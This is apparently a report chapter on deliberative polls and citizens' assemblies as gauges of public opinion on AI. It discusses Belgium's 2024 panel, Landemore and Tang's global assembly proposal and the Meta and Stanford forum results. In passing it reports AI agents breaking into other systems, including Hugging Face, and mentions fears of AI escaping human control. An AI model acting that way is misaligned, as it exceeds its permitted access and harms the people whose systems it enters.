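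## The case for deliberation as a guide to public concern

Every poll discussed so far recorded what people thought when asked, whether or not they had ever spent an hour thinking about AI. Larger samples measure those reactions more precisely, but the respondents are no better informed. Supporters of deliberation want to know what the public would think after studying the subject.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method's goal as revealing what "a representative microcosm of the public" would think with more time and resources. The argument for it starts from what political scientists call rational ignorance, which means that most people have little reason to study public policy because one vote almost never decides anything. Anthony Downs made this point in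 1957, long before he wrote about attention cycles. People answer pollsters even when they know little about the subject. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third gave an opinion on it.

Deliberation gives people more reason to read about an issue, because each person's voice counts in a small group and participants know they will have to defend their views to strangers. If organizers choose the participants at random, the group's conclusions also estimate what the rest of the public would conclude under the same conditions.

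Small changes in the answer choices have moved poll results on AI a long way, which suggests that many people haven't settled on a view. But the share of Americans who tell Pew they are worried has hardly changed in three years, which would be odd if people were making up their answers on the spot. These findings can both be true if people have a stable feeling about AI but no worked-out idea of what to do about it. In that case, deliberation would add little to what polls show about general worry but much more on policy, such as whether companies should have to wait before training a stronger model. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that demand for regulation has surged, but that polls give only "broad indicators" of how people would judge particular proposals.

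### How a citizens' assembly works

Organizers differ in the details, but most assemblies go through seven steps:

1. **Remit.** A government or another sponsor sets the question. A broad one leaves members free to raise their own worries, while a narrow one usually produces advice that officials can act on.
2. **Two-stage lottery.** Organizers invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education.
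3. **Evidence.** Experts and campaigners who disagree with each other make their case and answer members' questions.
4. **Facilitated discussion.** Members talk at small tables, where trained facilitators keep a few confident speakers from taking over.
5. **Drafting.** Members write recommendations in their own words.
6. **Vote.** The whole assembly votes on each recommendation, and many assemblies require a large majority.
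7. **Official reply.** The sponsor answers in public, ideally giving reasons for anything it rejects.

The second stage of the lottery is necessary because few people accept the invitation, and those who do aren't typical. Matching on age and region doesn't fully solve this. Suppose half the population worries about AI, and 6% of worried people accept but only 3% of the others do. Of 16,000 people invited, 480 worried people and 240 others would accept. A panel of 60 drawn from them would have about 40 worried members, even if it matched the census on age and region. Organizers can prevent this by asking about AI on the reply form and matching on that answer too, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change in 2020.

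All of this takes months. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes assemblies, sees the delay as an advantage because it may "slow things down just enough" for decisions about AI to be legitimate and to take safety into account. That is a reasonable argument for letting assemblies make decisions, but it is less relevant to anyone who wants a timely measure of public concern.

### Belgium's panel in 2024

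Belgium ran a citizens' panel on AI during its rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Organizers drew 60 people from 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). The panel met over three weekends from 24 February to April and had an oversight committee. The foreign ministry organized it, and had run a panel on European democracy in 2021 that produced 50 recommendations. The ministry said it chose AI this time because AI had very recently become "an extremely hot topic".

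That explanation implies that attention helped determine when the public got to deliberate. If attention to AI fades as Downs's account predicts, ministries may stop holding panels on it just when officials have fewer other signs of what people think.

The members produced nine key messages. According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the first was that AI must assist workers, not replace them, and that individuals, companies and unions would all have to adapt. The presidency's press release, carried by the Press Club in Brussels, named deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment as notable concerns that EU policy didn't sufficiently address. The Belgian foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) summed up the messages in *Citizen's panel on AI issues* as a call for a "responsible, ambitious and beneficial approach" that serves everyone's interests.

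The message on work is hard to disagree with, but as a headline it doesn't help a minister decide what to do about a company that replaces its translators with software. The environmental concern is more informative because the organizers could compare it with existing policy and find a gap.

The panel's results came too late to shape the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The European Parliament passed the act on 13 March, before the panel had finished, and member governments gave final approval on 21 May, four days before the results went to politicians and companies. The panel didn't fail at its own task, because the organizers had wanted a long-term vision for AI in Europe rather than amendments to a bill. But for informed opinion to influence the act, the panel would have had to take place at least a year earlier.

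The Belgian Federal Government's report on the panel also covers members' attitudes toward AI and democracy before and after the process. An assembly can therefore include a small deliberative poll. With 60 people, though, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so such figures are a much better guide to the members' views than to Belgian public opinion.

In 2025, the AI Center at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) dealt with this problem by surveying residents of French-speaking Switzerland before an assembly that met in person for four full days. The assembly produced proposals, but the survey numbers still measured first opinions because the respondents hadn't deliberated.

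### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, a random, representative sample first fills in a questionnaire on a set of policy proposals. Participants then get briefing materials that the organizers have vetted for balance, discuss the proposals in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they fill in the questionnaire again. They don't have to write anything else or reach agreement, and because their answers are confidential, they can change their minds, or refuse to, without the others knowing.

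Experts on both sides are important for a subject as unfamiliar as AI risk. At the Harvard event described above, people who knew little about the arguments raised their estimate of the danger by an average of 12 points after an evening centered on an advocate for one side. A deliberative poll with a slanted briefing could produce a similar change, and the organizers might mistake it for considered opinion.

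A control group shows how much of a change came from the event. Its members answer both questionnaires but don't deliberate. The effect of deliberation is

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose support for slowing AI rises from 50% to 62% among participants in a deliberation, while a frightening news story raises it from 50% to 55% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 7 of the 12 points. The 62% also matters for tracking because it estimates what informed people think now. The control group's 5-point rise measures how far ordinary opinion moved in the same weeks.

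Surveying the same people twice also makes a change easier to detect. If a share *a* of *n* participants switches to supporting a proposal and a share *b* switches away from it, the standard error of the net change is

√( (a + b − (a − b)²)/n )

If 20% of 400 participants switch toward a proposal during a deliberative poll and 10% switch away, support rises 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points. If support rose from 50% to 60% between two separate samples of 400, the margin would be about 6.9 points. Polling the same people twice gives the smaller margin, but only within one event. The next year's poll would have new participants, so a comparison between the two years would have the larger margin.

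In an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, 4,088 Americans chatted with AI models for about ten minutes on average, most of them about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, but only the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Information may therefore explain part of deliberation's effect on average opinion, while meeting opponents, in person or online, may be what brings the parties closer. The comparison can't prove this, because the chats were also far shorter than a deliberative poll.

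### What each method produces

| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 in Belgium | 393 to 962 Americans in the four polls that Hewitt and colleagues used |
| Usual length | Several days or weekends | Often a single weekend |
| Who chooses the wording | Members, during the event | Organizers, beforehand |
| Result | Recommendations, with reasons | Share supporting each proposal, before and after |

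The deliberative poll is easier to repeat. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held more than 150 of them on various subjects, so the procedure is well established. Organizers can give a new random sample the same questionnaire a year later and subtract one result from the other. They can't compare two assemblies' recommendations this way. If a second Belgian panel wrote that companies should "justify" replacing workers, readers could disagree about whether its members were more worried than those of 2024.

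An assembly is better than a deliberative poll at finding concerns that nobody thought to ask about. A questionnaire written in 2023 might have 30 good questions about chatbots and none about agents that break into other companies' systems. Members of an assembly can add that topic to the agenda themselves. A government that wanted to follow informed opinion over several years could reasonably use an assembly to find out which dangers matter to people, then a series of deliberative polls to measure how opinion on those dangers changes.

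### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Some supporters want deliberation to do more than advise one government. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (June 2023) placed the idea in a tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argued that a global assembly could counter the AI race between nations. They noted that one was already being set up, though it would start with climate change.

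The warnings of September 2026 gave the idea a more specific purpose. On 23 September, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of the most advanced AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

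Landemore and Tang begin by explaining why agreement among chief executives isn't enough. American companies race each other, and the United States races China. The fear that China will win if America slows down is also the main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang think the situation is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison people often make, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. No hunter prefers the hare, and one would go after it only for fear that another will.

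Invented numbers show how the two games differ. The table gives the payoff to one country, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. Slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one half, so trust alone can change the decision. If the payoff for racing ahead alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* however much the country trusts its rival.

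The argument therefore depends on whether governments believe a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. Landemore and Tang think it is, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. Someone who considers the danger small could easily disagree. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a government that believes this probably sees the race with China as a prisoner's dilemma.

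Trust is also harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose eight companies agree to slow down, each has a 90% chance of keeping its word, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all seven of a company's rivals comply is then only 48%. If any single defection counts as a race, the payoffs in the first table make the company slightly better off racing, even though each rival is quite reliable.

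Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Verification has started to take shape. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so rival companies have little reason to trust the results, and rival governments have even less. A group chosen from the world's population, and answerable to no company or state, is supposed to be more believable.

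Such an assembly would decide how fast the most capable systems should advance. Ordinary people can't inspect a model for dangerous abilities, so evaluators would still have to do that. But where to set a threshold depends on how much risk people will accept in return for new medicines or cheaper services, and computer scientists have no special authority on that. The proposal makes most sense if the assembly decides what is acceptable and the evaluators check whether companies comply.

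Getting both sides to trust the assembly would still be difficult. Organizers couldn't hold a real lottery in China without the government's permission. The briefings might also rely on American companies, because those companies know most about their own models, and this could lead Chinese officials to distrust the assembly. An oversight committee with members from both countries would help, but its members would have to agree on the evidence.

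### A faster version in three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore had set out a broader plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She objected to a July statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, which called on experts, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentioned society only as a beneficiary. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be that much time, she proposes three tiers that work at different speeds.

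In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft "constitution" within months, with separate results for regions that disagree. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions with each other. The last stage would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the earlier text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly, partly so that companies don't own a process they started.

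The first tier has a small precedent. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model.

That result doesn't solve the problem of who takes part, and Landemore concedes that chatbot users may be unrepresentative. The consultation would be a very large opt-in poll, and its size wouldn't make it representative. Another problem is that AI models would summarize the answers. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 models, which often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. The first tier could collect ideas quickly, but only the slower stages could show considered opinion, and only if organizers chose the participants by lottery.

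### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The Citizens' Track is a campaign for regular public deliberation in international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. According to Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, the campaign aims to put community assemblies and global deliberation "at the heart" of international decisions, and to give everyone affected by a local decision about AI a chance to inform it.

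The campaign mainly targets the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other groups discuss AI. On 31 July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next round, with practical steps for adding a citizens' track. Its white paper, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for a commitment to make public participation a permanent part of AI governance and to connect local deliberation with global forums. It warns that without this, efforts to deploy or govern AI will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

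Landemore and Tang's assembly would be a single body with a definite question, while the Citizens' Track starts with many local meetings. In September the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own. Local meetings could involve far more people, including in places that pollsters rarely reach. But if each community chooses its own members and questions, nobody can combine the results into an estimate of what the public thinks, or tell whether opinion has changed since the last round. The organizers could partly fix this by having every assembly choose its members by lottery and ask a few of the same questions.

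### An assembly that can't bind anyone

Neither plan would let citizens force a company or government to obey. No treaty recognizes a global assembly, and a state could ignore one without breaking any law. Critics can reasonably ask why a government that ignores its allies would listen to a few hundred citizens.

Landemore and Tang's answer follows from the stag hunt. If governments already prefer a shared slowdown and only fear being the first to commit, they need a reason to expect the others to comply, not an authority that can force them. Public terms set by a trusted group could give them that reason. Drivers likewise keep to one side of the road mainly because they expect other drivers to.

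Landemore replies more directly in her August essay. She compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She argues that states that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and could be shut out of joint safety research and preferential deals on chips. She admits that many countries that signed the declaration violate it every day, but considers a weak norm better than none.

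The comparison works better for general principles than for the pace of AI. The declaration gained its influence over decades, whereas an agreement to slow down could collapse in the months it takes one company to train a new model. Governments would also have to impose the penalties she describes, and the United States and China are the two best able to resist them. Denying chips to a small country is a real threat, but the United States controls much of the supply and is unlikely to cut itself off.

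The objection is much weaker against assemblies and deliberative polls meant only to inform officials. Governments don't have to obey ordinary polls either, and politicians still pay for them. A deliberative poll could show a legislature which limits on AI people support after hearing the case against those limits, and an assembly could agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone. Both uses depend on whether officials want the information and whether it is still current when they need it.

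## The case that deliberation cannot stand in for a changing public

A deliberative poll can show what a few hundred people think after a weekend of study. Critics doubt that those people still represent the wider public when the weekend ends, let alone a year later.

### Lafont's objection to blind deference

A lottery can select a group that resembles the public at first, but deliberation then makes the group less typical, because its members learn things the rest of the public hasn't. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues reported on "America in One Room", a weekend-long deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Republican participants moved by about 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, while the control group hardly changed.

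The philosopher Cristina Lafont sees this gap as a reason not to give such a group power. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that everyone else would have to obey it with "blind deference". In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to critics, she explains that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. By this definition, someone who knows nothing about AI isn't deferring blindly when she follows a party that shares her values. But an assembly contains people of every outlook, and unless its vote is unanimous, she can't tell whether the majority or the minority shares her values.

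Lafont imagines a proposal that wins 80% of a vote instead of 65% because people with no opinion copied an assembly's recommendation. The result would look like overwhelming support, which could badly hurt those campaigning against the proposal.

Lafont probably understates what an outsider can infer. If the lottery was fair and 70% of participants ended up supporting a rule, someone who knows nothing else about herself can infer a 70% chance that she would have supported it too. If the figure were 52%, she could infer little from the result. But people do know more about themselves. A translator who fears for her job may belong to a group that mostly voted the other way, in which case the overall figure would mislead her. Organizers can reduce this problem by publishing results for different groups, along with the participants' reasons.

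Her objection is also mainly to giving assemblies power, and a deliberative poll that only informs officials doesn't require anyone to defer to it. A weaker version of her objection still applies. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that considered judgment reflects "not the actual public will but a hypothetical one". A minister who wants to know how voters will react to a new AI law next month needs to know the actual public will. The control group's answers can show it, so organizers should publish them next to the participants' answers.

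### Who chooses the question

The sponsor of a deliberation decides what people deliberate about. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Meta held forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the questions were closely related to the AI products it sells.

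In Meta's 2023 forum, participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, including how human they should seem and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). Participants in the next forum discussed how AI agents should interact with users and give them "proactive, personalized experiences" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). The 2025 forum was about AI glasses. That November, Meta and other companies held a forum where participants discussed how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 2026). Participants in these forums were not asked whether companies should slow AI development.

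The choice of proposals can hide opposition. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked participants to rate three ways for AI glasses to record their surroundings: on their own, after asking permission, or only when the user tells them to. Someone who thought nobody should sell such glasses might support the last option as the least bad. The results would include her support for user control but not her main opinion, that the glasses shouldn't be sold.

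Briefings and speakers matter too. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed all three weekends of the Belgian panel on AI. They argue that the panel's questions took AI's development for granted, so members had no real opportunity to challenge it. After members were very critical of AI in the early sessions, the organizers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" their negative view. A moderator also cut off a participant who noted that a discussion of AI in war had covered Ukraine but not Gaza. More than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart saw no critics from trade unions or digital-rights groups.

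Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mostly lent legitimacy to existing policy. The evidence that the organizers steered the panel is good, but the evidence that this changed the result is weaker. The researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and no second panel heard different speakers. The members still said that AI must not replace workers, so the organizers clearly didn't remove all criticism.

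Defenders of deliberation can fairly reply that ordinary polls have the same problem. Rasmussen Reports, for example, left AI off its list of issues. But a slanted briefing probably does more damage, because it can shape a whole weekend, while a poll question takes seconds.

A better defense is that organizers can choose different questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how the lab used the same method in October 2025 to consult Americans about regulation. Participants discussed consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI systems to make decisions about people. Organizers could also measure the effect of a briefing by randomly giving half the participants one written by critics of the sponsor.

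Keeping an agenda fair is harder when the aim is to track change over time. Meta's forums moved from chatbots to agents to glasses, so they stayed up to date, but only a few general questions were comparable from year to year. Repeating the 2023 proposals would have allowed more comparison, but participants would have spent most of their time on an older product.

### Opinions that drifted back

If people return to their old opinions a few months after deliberating, critics can say that the event produced a temporary mood of its own. "America in One Room" is one of the best tests of whether people do return to them, because Fishkin and colleagues kept surveying the participants and the control group for more than a year.

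The research organization NORC recruited 523 registered voters for the weekend and 844 for the control group from its randomly selected, nationally representative panel. Participants rated 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy from 0 to 10, before and after deliberating. For the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's ratings into a single score, from most liberal to most conservative. Deliberation brought the parties' average positions closer together on 20 of the 26.

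By the July 2020 surveys, ten months later, opinions on these policies had moved considerably back toward where they started. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group, they found no clear lasting effect on policy opinions.

Some other effects lasted. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They also became more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That improvement hadn't appeared right after the weekend, so they seem to have learned it on their own later.

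In October 2020, participants also planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", but the pathways they measured explain only a small part of it. They estimate that the change in policy opinions over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 points among people with moderate scores.

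Fishkin and colleagues argue that people's return to their old opinions doesn't undermine deliberation as a form of consultation. Organizers want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good reply if people forgot what they had learned. It would be less convincing if they remembered the arguments but returned to their old opinions anyway, because the original change might then have come from the social setting. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people who changed back still remembered the arguments that had moved them, not just whether they knew who controls Congress.

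The five subjects in Dallas did not include AI. Opinions about AI may last longer, because fewer people have an old party position to return to, or they may change faster, because the technology does. Either way, anyone tracking considered opinion should recruit new participants each time. By July 2020, the 2019 group's opinions were no longer fresh considered judgments, and its members were more politically engaged than other voters.

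### From recruitment to report

Meta's 2023 forum shows how long a deliberation can take. YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in the control group. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. On the weekend of 28–29 October, 1,545 people deliberated online. Chang and colleagues published the results in April 2024, more than five months later.

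The table compares this with the later forums. It leaves out recruitment, so the full process took longer in every case.

| Subject | Participants met | Results available | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | October 2023 | April 2024 | 5 to 6 months |
| AI agents | October 2024 | April 2025 | 6 months |
| AI agents (several companies) | November 2025 | By 17 March 2026 | 4 months |
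| AI glasses | November 2025 | June 2026 | 7 months |

A delay of several months matters more for AI than for pensions. By October 2024, a year after the chatbot forum, the lab said that generative AI had "moved beyond AI chatbots". Participants discussed agents in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their opinions might be the same today, but nobody can tell from the published results.

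Laws can change just as quickly. The lab's October 2025 deliberation was about proposals in the Colorado AI Act, which the state had passed in 2024. On 14 May 2026, about seven months later, Colorado's governor signed a law that repealed and replaced the act before it took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado had considered rules that never came into force. The organizers had some warning, since lawmakers had already tried and failed to amend the act in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

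These cases don't show that deliberation has to be slow. The deliberation itself took one weekend, and organizers could publish the main percentages within a week or two, as pollsters do, and analyze the transcripts later. Recruiting participants and preparing briefings would still take time, but organizers could shorten both by keeping a standing pool of volunteers and updating old materials.

Results also go out of date at different speeds. Opinions on how unpredictable a chatbot should be may be of little use for judging an agent that makes purchases. But the 2023 participants also discussed whether a chatbot should tell people it is a bot, and two years later participants in the agents forum still prioritized knowing when they were dealing with an AI. The new Colorado law still covers AI used in important decisions about people, so opinions on consumers' rights may remain useful even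 though the original act is gone. Deliberations about general principles should therefore stay relevant longer than those about a particular product or bill.

### What repeated polls could do for less

Officials may not need deliberation at all. In the forum on AI glasses, American participants liked user control best and constant automatic recording least both before and after deliberating, so a sponsor who wanted only that ranking could have stopped after the first questionnaire.

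Polls are also much better at detecting small changes. A change of about 2 points between two polls of 5,000 people each would be enough to rule out chance, while two events the size of this forum, which had 319 American participants, would need a change of about 8 points. Pollsters can ask again a month later, whereas organizers of a deliberation have to find experts and hundreds of people willing to give up a weekend.

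Chang and colleagues answer that an unchanged opinion is still a useful result, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it. That is true, and nobody can know in advance which opinions will survive deliberation. An ordinary poll in 2019 would not have shown that some Republican opinions on immigration could move by 40 points. But this supports deliberating occasionally on difficult choices, and doesn't show that deliberation is the best way to follow general worry about AI from month to month.

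A pollster could also give a random half of the sample a short, balanced briefing and compare the two halves' answers. This would cost less than a deliberative poll and would partly show how information affects opinion. Like the AI chats that Hewitt and colleagues tested, though, the briefing probably wouldn't bring the parties closer together, because people would read it alone.

### Following the public or correcting it

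The objections so far rest on the premise that a gap between participants and the public is a problem. But someone might want deliberation to correct the public mood, and would then hold the event because of that gap.

Revel and Pénigaud describe two standards that help separate these aims. Under the "mirror" criterion, people should be able to recognize themselves in a picture of public opinion. Under the "reflective" criterion, they should have considered what they want in light of other people's values. Ordinary polls do better on the mirror criterion, and deliberative polls do better on the reflective one.

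Suppose a frightening but false story about AI raises the share of people who are worried from 50% to 60% in ordinary polls, while the share in a new group of deliberators stays at 50%. Someone who wants deliberation to follow the public mood would say it had failed, while someone who wants it to correct that mood would say it had worked. The two could accept the same figures and disagree about whether the government should pay for another round.

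A third aim is to track considered opinion. Under this aim, deliberators should become more worried after a real incident if the evidence warrants it, and less worried if the evidence becomes more reassuring, even if the public remains afraid.

Correction is riskier because someone has to decide in advance that the public is wrong. The Belgian organizers changed their speakers because they thought members had become too negative about AI. A government that dismisses warnings about AI could go further and commission a panel to reassure voters, and an organization that campaigns for a pause could commission one to alarm them.

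Lafont argues that citizens have to change each other's minds and can't leave this to a small group. Her account suggests a safer way to use a panel's results. If a panel found fears of AI exaggerated, it would have to publish its reasons and try to persuade people, who could read them and still be worried.

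## Do people who deliberate change their view as the public does?

If deliberation can track public concern about AI, people who deliberate in different years should reach different views when something real has changed. Researchers don't seem to have set out to test this, but the forums that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organized with Meta come closest to a test. The subject changed each year, from chatbots to AI agents to AI glasses, but the organizers always asked participants, before and after they deliberated, whether AI had a positive impact on their lives.

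### Three forums and one repeated question

All three forums were deliberative polls in which participants met by video in small groups. The organizers recruited each country's sample separately, so the forums amount to eleven deliberations in nine countries.

Chang and colleagues report that in the American part of the 2023 forum, 393 people deliberated and 238 people in the control group completed both surveys. Both groups came from the third of YouGov's American respondents who were interested in attending, so their answers can't show what the other two-thirds would have thought.

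The 2024 forum had 887 participants in five countries, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and its control groups had 1,033 people in total, according to Chang and colleagues. There were 319 participants in the United States and 261 in India in 2025.

The table shows results from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's American and Indian reports on the 2025 forum. The "positive impact" figure combines answers to three questions, about everyday life, the work environment and personal life. The lab calculated the changes itself, so one differs by a tenth of a point from the difference between the rounded percentages.

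| Year | Country | Positive before | Positive after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
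| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |

Only the United States and India appear twice, so only they allow a comparison over time.

### The American comparison

American participants were less favorable to AI in 2025 than in 2023, both before and after deliberating. The margins of error below are calculated as if the two groups were simple random samples.

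| | 2023 (393 people) | 2025 (319 people) | Fall in points | Margin for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 49.8% | 38.2% | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| After deliberation | 54.4% | 47.2% | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The margin in the second row, for example, is

1.96 × √(0.544 × 0.456/393 + 0.472 × 0.528/319) = 0.074

or 7.4 points. The fall in first opinions is well beyond chance, and weighting would change that only if the design effect were above about 2.5. The fall in considered opinion is just within the margin. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of nearly 15 points, so a real fall is likely but not established.

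The lab's American report puts the second fall at 9.7 points, which would exceed the margin. But the same sentence gives the two percentages as 54.4 and 47.2, a difference of 7.2 points. It also attributes the 2025 result to the Industry-Wide Forum, a separate event about AI agents that Meta and five other companies held in the same month as the forum on glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the Industry-Wide Forum had 503 participants from the United States and India. The 9.7 figure may have come from a different set of results.

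The samples are also too small to show that deliberation softened the fall, even though considered opinion dropped 4.4 points less than first opinion did. Chang and colleagues marked the 4.6-point American rise in 2023 as significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which implies a standard error of between 1.8 and 2.3 points. If the shifts in people's answers varied about as much in 2025, the margin of error for the difference between the two years' rises is roughly 5 to 7 points, so a gap of 4.4 could easily be chance.

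People arriving at Stanford's forums should hold opinions similar to the wider public's. But participants arrived much less positive in 2025 than in 2023, and national polls didn't show a similar fall. Over the same period, concern barely moved in Pew's surveys and fell in Gallup's.

The difference in questions may explain some of this. Pew and Gallup ask about AI in general, while the forums asked about the participant's own life, and someone can be disappointed by a chatbot without thinking AI harms society. The first American group may also have included more people who were enthusiastic about new technology, although the two groups were nearly identical on the traits the organizers reported. The average age was 47 in 2023 and 48 in 2025, about half were women each time, and a little over 60% had at least some college education.

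That possibility undermines the comparison, because the same people answered before and after the weekend. If the 2025 volunteers were less enthusiastic from the start, they would probably have been less enthusiastic afterwards too. Both figures would then have fallen even if nobody in the country had changed their mind. So the parallel falls are consistent with tracking but weak evidence for it.

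In India, by contrast, first opinions became 6.4 points more favorable between 2024 and 2025, while considered opinion fell by 0.8 points. If a fifth of the 2024 participants were Indian, the margins of error for these changes are about 8 and 7 points, so both could be due to chance. In both countries considered opinion moved less than first opinion, which is consistent with deliberation filtering out passing moods. But 83% of Indian participants were already positive after the 2024 forum, so considered opinion there had little room to rise.

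The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes its Indian participants as representative of the general population, but this is hard to accept. About 62% were men, 45% had a degree and 63% lived in urban areas, while most people in India live in villages.

Even a flawless comparison would show little about people's views of AI risk, because the question is whether AI improves a person's own life. An accountant could answer yes because AI saves her an hour a day and still believe that it might escape human control. The forums had no repeated question about that danger.

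### Why every group became more favorable

Participants became more positive in all eleven deliberations, by an average of about 7 points. If deliberation had no effect and each group were equally likely to move either way, the chance of eleven rises would be 1 in 2,048. South Africa's rise of 1.1 points could be chance on its own, but chance is very unlikely to explain all eleven rises.

The lab says people changed their views because they learned something. Alice Siu, its associate director, said the shift at the 2023 forum was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI, and that this "underscores the value of informed discussion", according to CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab. The quiz the lab gave in 2025 shows that participants did learn. The table gives the share who answered each question correctly.

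| Quiz question | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51% | 79% | 57% | 75% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% | 35% | 33% |
| What a hallucination is (a false answer that a model presents as fact) | 38% | 55% | 39% | 48% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% | 38% | 42% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% | 17% | 16% |

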